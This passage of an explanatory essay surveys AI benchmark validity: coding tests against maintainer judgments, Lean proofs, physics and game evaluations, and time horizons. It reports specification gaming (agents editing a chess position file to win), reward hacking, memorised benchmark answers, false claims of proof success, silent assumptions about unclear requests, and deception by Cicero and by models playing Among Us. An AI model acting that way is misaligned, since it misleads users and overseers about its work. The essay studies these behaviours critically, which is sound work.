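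The evidence that test scores rise faster than maintainers' scores is much weaker. The main estimate, 9.6 points a year, is less than twice its standard error and comes from fitting lines to only five models. Leaving out GPT-5, which did not lead this benchmark when it came out, cuts the estimate to 4.1 points and more than doubles its standard error. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The difference looks clearer without normalisation, partly because normalisation divides the maintainers' scores by 0.68, which increases their yearly gains by almost half. METR calls the result suggestive at most.

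Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed the kind of fault they are meant to catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were changes that passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Real progress can therefore raise a model's test score a generation before it raises the rate of merges.

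METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The models are also old, and METR notes that newer ones might perform differently. The 24-point gap applies to first attempts by agents from 2024 and 2025.

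The study measures criterion narrowing alone, because the tests and the maintainers judged work on the same tasks. Task selection is a separate error, and the two add together. If p is again the share of work that testers can check, and m1 and m0 are a model's true mean scores on checkable and other work, then

reported score − true mean = (reported score − m1) + (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)

METR's gap is an estimate of the first bracket for 95 tasks. The study provides no evidence about the second term, since all 95 tasks came with tests. If agents do worse on software work that nobody has written tests for, the full error is larger than 24 points. If they do better on such work, the two errors partly cancel.

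### Tests that reject good solutions

Tests can also fail work that a maintainer would accept. METR showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because METR did not choose the changes at random and a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five tasks.

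OpenAI found many more faults when it audited the problems that models struggled with. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, even though OpenAI had screened the benchmark for such faults in 2024.

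The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer had written a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load a function of that name, so an agent that solves the problem without one fails before the tests check any of its code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. For example, one developer fixed three bugs in a mathematical function together. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

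The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI and METR also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers considered whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes, which could deserve rejection for other reasons as well.

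The two kinds of mistake affect strong and weak models differently. Suppose a share g of a model's changes are good, the tests wrongly reject a share b of the good ones, and they wrongly accept a share a of the bad ones. Then

reported score = g × (1 − b) + (1 − g) × a

Suppose the tests wrongly accept 40% of bad changes (a = 0.4) and wrongly reject 10% of good ones (b = 0.1). A model with 30% good changes scores 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, which is 25 points too high. A model with 90% good changes scores 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, which is 5 points too low. The true difference between them is 60 points, but the benchmark shows 30. As models improve, wrong rejections come to outnumber wrong acceptances. But this calculation assumes the error rates are fixed. If newer models fail mostly on quality, as some of those in METR's study did, the tests will wrongly accept a larger share of their bad changes.

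OpenAI might have repaired the faulty tests, but it also found that models can encounter the original fixes during training, because the projects in SWE-bench are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this setting and the software version that introduced it.

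To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. A test that requires a name the task description doesn't mention therefore favours models that have seen the answer. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

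OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

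Some of the faults, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require, make scores too low. Tests that check too little make scores too high because they let incomplete fixes through, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of them, since failing them all would have limited its score to about 70%. Lax tests could explain some of those passes, and guessing or remembering the hidden requirements could explain others.

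OpenAI traces the faults to where the tasks come from. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode that tries to grade a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks for their own repositories and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

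Every task has a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would not merge a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The grading is designed to avoid both accepting bad solutions and rejecting good ones. Hidden tests still check behaviour, but for complex tasks a language model can adapt them to the agent's names and wording, so a correct solution doesn't fail just because it lacks a function called get_annotation. A script also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model judges the code's style and design. Before a task is added to the benchmark,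 its writer tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a good solution that the rubric would wrongly reject.

One task asks the agent to create a single function for printing warnings and to use it everywhere in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the printed output would pass. Under the rubric, this is a blocker, because a warning's lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where warnings go.

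That is a sound objection, but another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up later. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, so "mergeable" depends partly on who is reviewing. FrontierCode has one maintainer write the rubric, which makes the grading repeatable, but the standard is still one person's judgment. Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, though they apply the figure to wrong acceptances in one place and to all grading errors in another.

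Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The maintainers also added criteria for thoroughness, which cover things an agent should do without being told. For instance, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

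| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

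A change that clears every blocker on FrontierCode can still lose marks for style, so the share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher. The scores therefore don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge. They also can't be compared with METR's 24 points, because a low score on FrontierCode may mean that the code doesn't work or that it works but is badly made, and because the tasks are much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified.

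The models' scores span 28 points on version 2.0, compared with 11 on version 1.1. Models that looked nearly equal on the older tasks differ a good deal on the new ones, which are larger and have stricter criteria. Because the difficulty and the criteria changed together, how much each contributed can't be determined from the totals.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised one of them by citing its score on FrontierCode 1.1. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking the rubrics. There is no sign that Cognition designed version 2.0 to favor its own model. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and ranks sixth on version 2.0.

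### Putting the ambiguity back

FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately short. In the benchmark's first version, they were about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. An agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines. This restores some of the ambiguity that other benchmarks remove, but mainly the kind that careful reading can resolve. Some requests stay unclear however long an agent studies the files, and in those cases the agent should ask for clarification.

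*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests of this kind by taking clear data-science tasks and making an ambiguous copy of each. In the original tasks, an agent receives a table of data and has to build a model that predicts one of its columns, called the target. The copies leave it unclear which column is the target in 51 tasks and how the predictions will be scored in another 61.

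In the original version of one task, the goal is to predict the column "count", the number of bikes rented each hour. To make the task ambiguous, the researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2", and asked only for a prediction of the "value". The decoy contains the same numbers in a different order, and the researchers tried to make it about as easy to predict as the real target. They also checked whether statistical methods or language models could tell which column was intended, and none did reliably better than chance.

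For the scoring tasks, they left the data unchanged and replaced the description of the metric with a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure". The task description then doesn't specify whether an agent checking aerial photographs for cacti should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers, and the choice affects its score.

Each agent worked under three conditions. It received the clear task, the ambiguous task with nobody to ask, or the ambiguous task with permission to ask one question of fewer than 50 words before it started modelling. Another language model answered the question truthfully, but only about the missing information. The original benchmark's grader scored the work every time. These are the results for the 51 tasks with an unclear target, where scores run from 0 to 1:

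| Agent's model | Clear task | Ambiguous task | Ambiguous, one question allowed | Predicted the wrong column when it couldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |

The loss of score is unsurprising, because an agent choosing at random between two equally plausible columns would be wrong half the time. Stoisser and colleagues want agents to notice that the request is unclear and say so, not to guess correctly what the user meant. Even agents that couldn't ask could have stated in their final answer that they had assumed one column and would switch if the user meant the other. GPT-5.4 did so in 4% of its runs and the other four models never did. Otherwise, the user received a working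 model and a valid file of predictions, with no warning that the agent had assumed which column to use.

Leaving out the metric did less damage, lowering already low scores by 0.04 to 0.09. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a proper model for the wrong metric. In another 8% to 49%, it submitted something close to a blank answer, such as the same prediction for every case. When agents were allowed to ask a question, the wrong-metric runs nearly disappeared. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still submitted near-blank answers in a third of its runs and GPT-5.4 Nano in almost half, so the missing metric can't have been the main cause of those failures.

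Asking helped in both sets of tasks, so the agents could use the information once they had it. Results with a real client would probably differ, because the client might give a vague or mistaken answer but would also allow a second question.

The agents were poor at judging when to ask. The researchers tried instructions that encouraged questions and instructions that discouraged them. Under the discouraging version, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the tasks with unclear targets and in none of the clear ones. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of cases. The encouraging version produced many needless questions. Of the questions Haiku asked about clear tasks in the target set, 88% were about style. No model got the balance right in both sets of tasks under either version.

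The experiment's main weakness is that a wrong prediction in the no-questions condition does not show whether the agent missed the ambiguity or noticed it and went ahead without telling anyone. To distinguish the two cases, Stoisser and colleagues had a model judge read each agent's written reasoning and code. On the unclear targets, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in 64% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%, while the other two models almost never did. So some agents often noticed the ambiguity but did not mention it in their answer. On the missing metrics, four of the five models never mentioned the gap in their reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it vaguely in 9% of runs.

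Stoisser and colleagues infer from this that agents don't recognise a missing metric. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model can notice something without writing it down. The difference affects how to fix the behaviour, since an agent that doesn't notice the gap needs to get better at reading requests, while one that notices but doesn't mention it needs only to report what it has already worked out.

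The rates in *Ambig-DS* also shouldn't be read as estimates for ordinary work, because real tables seldom have columns called "val_1" and "val_2" and real requests usually come with some context. The five models are no longer the newest either. The design still overcomes one objection to ambiguous tasks, that nobody can score them. The researchers made both versions of each task, so they know which requests need a question, and a program can check whether the agent asked one. Two other benchmarks, Ambig-SWE and ClarEval, apply similar methods to software engineering and code generation.

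## Mathematics and games

Mathematics and games allow stricter checks than unit tests, which a faulty program can pass because they cover only a few inputs. A valid proof covers every case of a theorem, and the rules of chess determine who has won. These fields show how much a score can establish when grading is almost perfect, and what people still have to judge.

### Three ways to check mathematics

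Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss a small theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. They pair the theorem with a bad proof, which relies on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

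The loosest check covers only the final answer. An examiner could ask for the smallest value of the expression in that range, which is 0. A model that followed the bad proof would also answer 0 and get full marks.

A stricter check is to have an expert read and grade a written proof, as olympiads do. The expert would spot the bad factorisation at once, but experts are scarce and reading proofs takes time.

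The strictest check requires a formal proof. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program tests every step against the rules of logic. The program would reject the bad factorisation because the two sides aren't equal. Formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

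Most tests of mathematical skill still use the loosest check. MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, set out to go beyond final answers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists 12 benchmarks that it has added:

| Type of check | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 6 | 394 |
| Written proof, with human graders or reviewers | 4 | 38 |
| Model judge decides whether the model rejected a false claim | 1 | 87 |
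| Formal proof in Lean | 1 | 41 |

Final answers account for 70% of the problems and human-graded proofs for 7%.

### How quickly models learned to write proofs

In spring 2025, the leading models matched top human competitors on contests such as AIME, where the answer is a number, but they wrote very poor proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors graded each problem out of seven points.

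The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it had no rigorous solution.

Petrov and colleagues trace some of the faults to training that rewards a final answer in a marked box. One problem asked for all positive integers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, then put only 2 in the box. Models also tended to assert that a pattern found in small cases always holds, which is often good enough when only the final answer is graded.

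USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems and graded more strictly, so the low scores can't all be due to the grading. The false claims of success are better evidence, because difficulty alone doesn't explain them.

Models caught up within months. Epoch AI points out that the official judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard there, with proofs in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A panel of models graded those proofs, and people then reviewed all of them.

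Because of criterion narrowing, final-answer scores overstated how well models could write proofs in early 2025, though they were a fairly good guide a year later. Criterion narrowing also made the models' progress look slower than it was. AIME scores were already close to the maximum in 2025, so anyone who followed only those would have missed most of the improvement in proofs.

When an olympiad problem begins "Prove that", the contestant also knows that the statement is true. Researchers often don't know whether a conjecture is true, and MathArena tests how models handle this uncertainty by giving them false statements adapted from recent research. As of May 2026, models frequently claimed to prove these statements, a fault that a test made only of true statements can't detect.

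### Research results in autumn 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* also reported in May that models could not yet use Lean reliably on hard research problems. By autumn, AI systems were writing formal proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

On 8 September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, or "blow up", when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents were involved. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Later that month, it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Computer scientists had long used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are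 hard.

These results avoid two weaknesses of the coding benchmarks. The models could not have memorised solutions that nobody had published, and Lean rejects an incomplete proof even if it works on a few examples.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three came with Lean code, whereas about 45% of all the papers did. That fits the view that formal proofs prevent such mistakes, but one sign error is weak evidence.

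### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This plausible-looking version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

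In autumn 2026, OpenAI proved that a version of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

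Answering that question can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

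In other cases, the formal theorem clearly differs from the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems from OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it proved the main result.

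Smaller projects have the same problem. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs for economics and computer science, found that matching formal statements to the original papers was its most common source of errors. For instance, the Lean code could assume something it was supposed to prove.

#### The written argument

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the incorrect proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked it to translate it into Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. This established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

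They found a more technical mismatch in the Navier–Stokes result. One step bounds the size of a function using the derivatives of another. The paper's version needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore a weaker claim. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and don't say the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's own argument.

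How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but is less concerned about differences in the argument. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the method will read the paper, and still has to check its argument by hand.

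#### Whether the problem was worth solving

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that goes back to Paul Erdős. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes mathematicians who had verified the proof, one of whom called the question "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry". They were also judging the problem's importance, which can't be inferred from the proof's validity. Most of the autumn results concerned problems that people had chosen years earlier, so their importance had already been judged.

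Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems measures the wrong thing. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It acknowledges that models can solve major open problems. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), it also describes solving problems as a tool and a proxy for understanding, and warns that AI companies are using the proxy as a benchmark. For other benchmarks, this problem is called criterion narrowing.

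DeMillo and Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, so a flood of unreadable proofs uses up their attention without adding to what they know. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. Human mathematicians had already produced arguments too long for any one of them to absorb, including the original classification of finite simple groups.

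Nguyen's reply defends the value of the results, but it doesn't make the number of results a measure of understanding. The declaration doesn't show that models lack the skill to explain their methods. It complains that companies announce solutions "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup" (quoted in Pachter, 2026, *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*), so a hurried paper may reflect the company's schedule more than the model's ability.

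#### Who deserves credit

The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Even a valid proof can be presented as more original than it is. This matters for evaluation as well as fairness, because a model that completes a nearly finished programme of research has shown less ability than one that starts from nothing. Only people who know the earlier literature can tell the two cases apart.

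### When the answer key is wrong

Grading final answers remains the practical choice in fields where formal proofs are rare, such as physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

To make grading automatic, the researchers replaced formula answers with numerical ones. One physicist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. A correct formula can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers added specific values, such as a refractive index of 1.5, and graded the resulting number.

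With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Each agent had one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Astra's score was initially lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the reference solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of those problems was right. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were corrected. If there were four, even a flawless agent could have scored at most 92% against the original key.

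Faulty reference answers lower strong models' scores more than weak models', as do unit tests that reject good code. If reviewers look for these faults by checking only the model answers marked wrong, their corrections can raise a score but never lower it. The risk of inflated scores is small here, because a wrong answer is unlikely to match a long decimal by chance.

The one problem that Astra failed, and that no other agent solved, was the least well defined. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the solution involved some play on the terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers do face imprecise data and sometimes have to bend the rules. A single problem proves little, but the 49 that Astra solved were all better defined.

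Suitable problems were difficult to find in some areas. Quantum field theory has many hard calculations with checkable answers, but other fields have fewer. The need for an answer key therefore influenced which topics the test covered, even within theoretical physics.

### Why games are easy to score

The designer of a game has already removed the ambiguity that makes other work hard to grade. The rules of chess specify which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won, so a player knows the goal even without knowing the best move.

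Games also provide a score without an answer key. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A player with an Elo rating 200 points above an opponent's should average 0.76 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The scale has no maximum, so a stronger model can always earn a higher rating if it has strong enough opponents. But the rating describes only results against those opponents in that game.

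Epoch AI suggests that a series of card games, such as Magic: The Gathering, could test whether a model learns from experience the way people do when they play a game many times. Short questions miss this ability. As of May 2026, Epoch AI thought the existing evidence on whether models have it was negative but patchy.

### When winning conflicts with other values

Researchers can also use game scores to study how a system behaves when the winning move is unethical. The best-known test of this is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* It contains 134 text adventures in which players read scenes, choose what to do next and earn points for reaching goals in the story. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for harmful conduct, including deception, violence and attempts to gain power.

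Agents trained to maximise points tended to do more harm. Instructions to behave morally reduced the harm but usually lowered the agents' scores somewhat. Ranking the agents by points alone would have hidden the differences in harm. The agents date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.

A program can count points exactly, but deciding whether a remark in a story is deceptive or merely tactful requires judgment, which a model supplied. The setting is also fictional, so an agent that robs a merchant may be playing a role, as a human player might. Its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with a real customer's money.

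In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told agents to win against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some agents, including one running OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to edit the file that recorded the position instead of playing better moves. The rules of chess forbid this, but nothing on the computer enforced them, and the agents had been told only to win. Someone could argue that they did as they were told, because the task left open what counts as winning.

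### Social games

Unlike chess, Diplomacy involves conversation and trust. Seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered a system called Cicero in an online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

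Cicero's score in Diplomacy doesn't show whether it won through negotiation or tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They concluded that Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents through strategy but was limited at persuasion and deception. Its win rate therefore overstated its skill at negotiation, which had made Diplomacy an attractive test.

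The score doesn't show whether a player was honest either. Cicero's designers had tried to make it largely truthful, but in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argued that it had planned betrayals and broken deals. They had to read its messages to judge this, since a win by betrayal earns the same points as a fair one.

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. *Among Us* works similarly. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play both sides of *Among Us* and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Because the game assigns the secret roles, researchers have a record of who is lying about them, which they don't have for ordinary conversations.

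That exactness comes with limits on what games can show about deception. Werewolf players have agreed that others may lie to them, so a model that lies well there has shown a skill, not a disposition to deceive people who expect the truth. A model that refuses to lie will lose. The games also usually end within hours, and what players say doesn't affect their careers or friendships or hurt anyone outside the game. To find out whether an AI system would mislead a client to close a sale, evaluators have to study a case in which misleading the client is wrong.

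### General ability or exact feedback

Results in mathematics are good evidence that high scores on checkable tasks reflect real ability. DeMillo and Lipton count 17 branches of mathematics in OpenAI's October papers. At olympiad level, the gap between models' ability to find answers and their ability to write proofs mostly disappeared within a year of spring 2025. A sceptic could reasonably have said that spring that models had learned to guess answers without learning to reason, and would have expected the gap to persist.

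Others reply that mathematics offers unusually exact feedback, and that success there shows what models can do when such feedback exists. Proofs are harder to check than numerical answers but can still be checked, so progress from numerical answers to proofs doesn't show that models will do as well on work that nobody can check. If models learn best where a program can reward them, they should be strongest in these fields. The mathematical results can't show whether such training also improves other skills.

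Theoretical physics is a partial test because it combines exact calculation with looser kinds of thinking. Chandra and colleagues observe that a physicist constructs a theory, then finds a good question to ask of it, and only later does a calculation with a definite answer. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in the field by an agent working alone, although agents did the calculations almost perfectly. In their experience, agents also lack a physicist's taste. When asked for new problems, agents focus on details that people find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the first is too hard.

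The reply predicts this, but Chandra and colleagues present it as an impression they could not quantify, and other explanations are possible. AI companies may have put more effort into famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians had left them a long list of precise questions. To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents a field of physics instead of a problem, then ask physicists which of the resulting questions they would want to work on, without telling them the source.

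## Agents on longer and less defined work

An olympiad problem is fully specified in a few lines, but much paid work takes days and depends on people, files and priorities missing from the instructions. Evaluators have tried to make tests more like such work by making tasks longer and less well defined. Adding length has been much easier, because a program can grade a long task as strictly as a short one.

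### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some of them:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
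| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff did the shortest tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks.

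Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers converted any partial scores to pass or fail. For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On the same curve, its chance of success on a four-hour task is 20%.

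A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

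METR's method needs tasks that a stranger can finish from the instructions alone and that a program can score. METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task. Selecting tasks and removing ambiguity are therefore part of the design. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, it removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

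### How firm the numbers are

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their graph became famous, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

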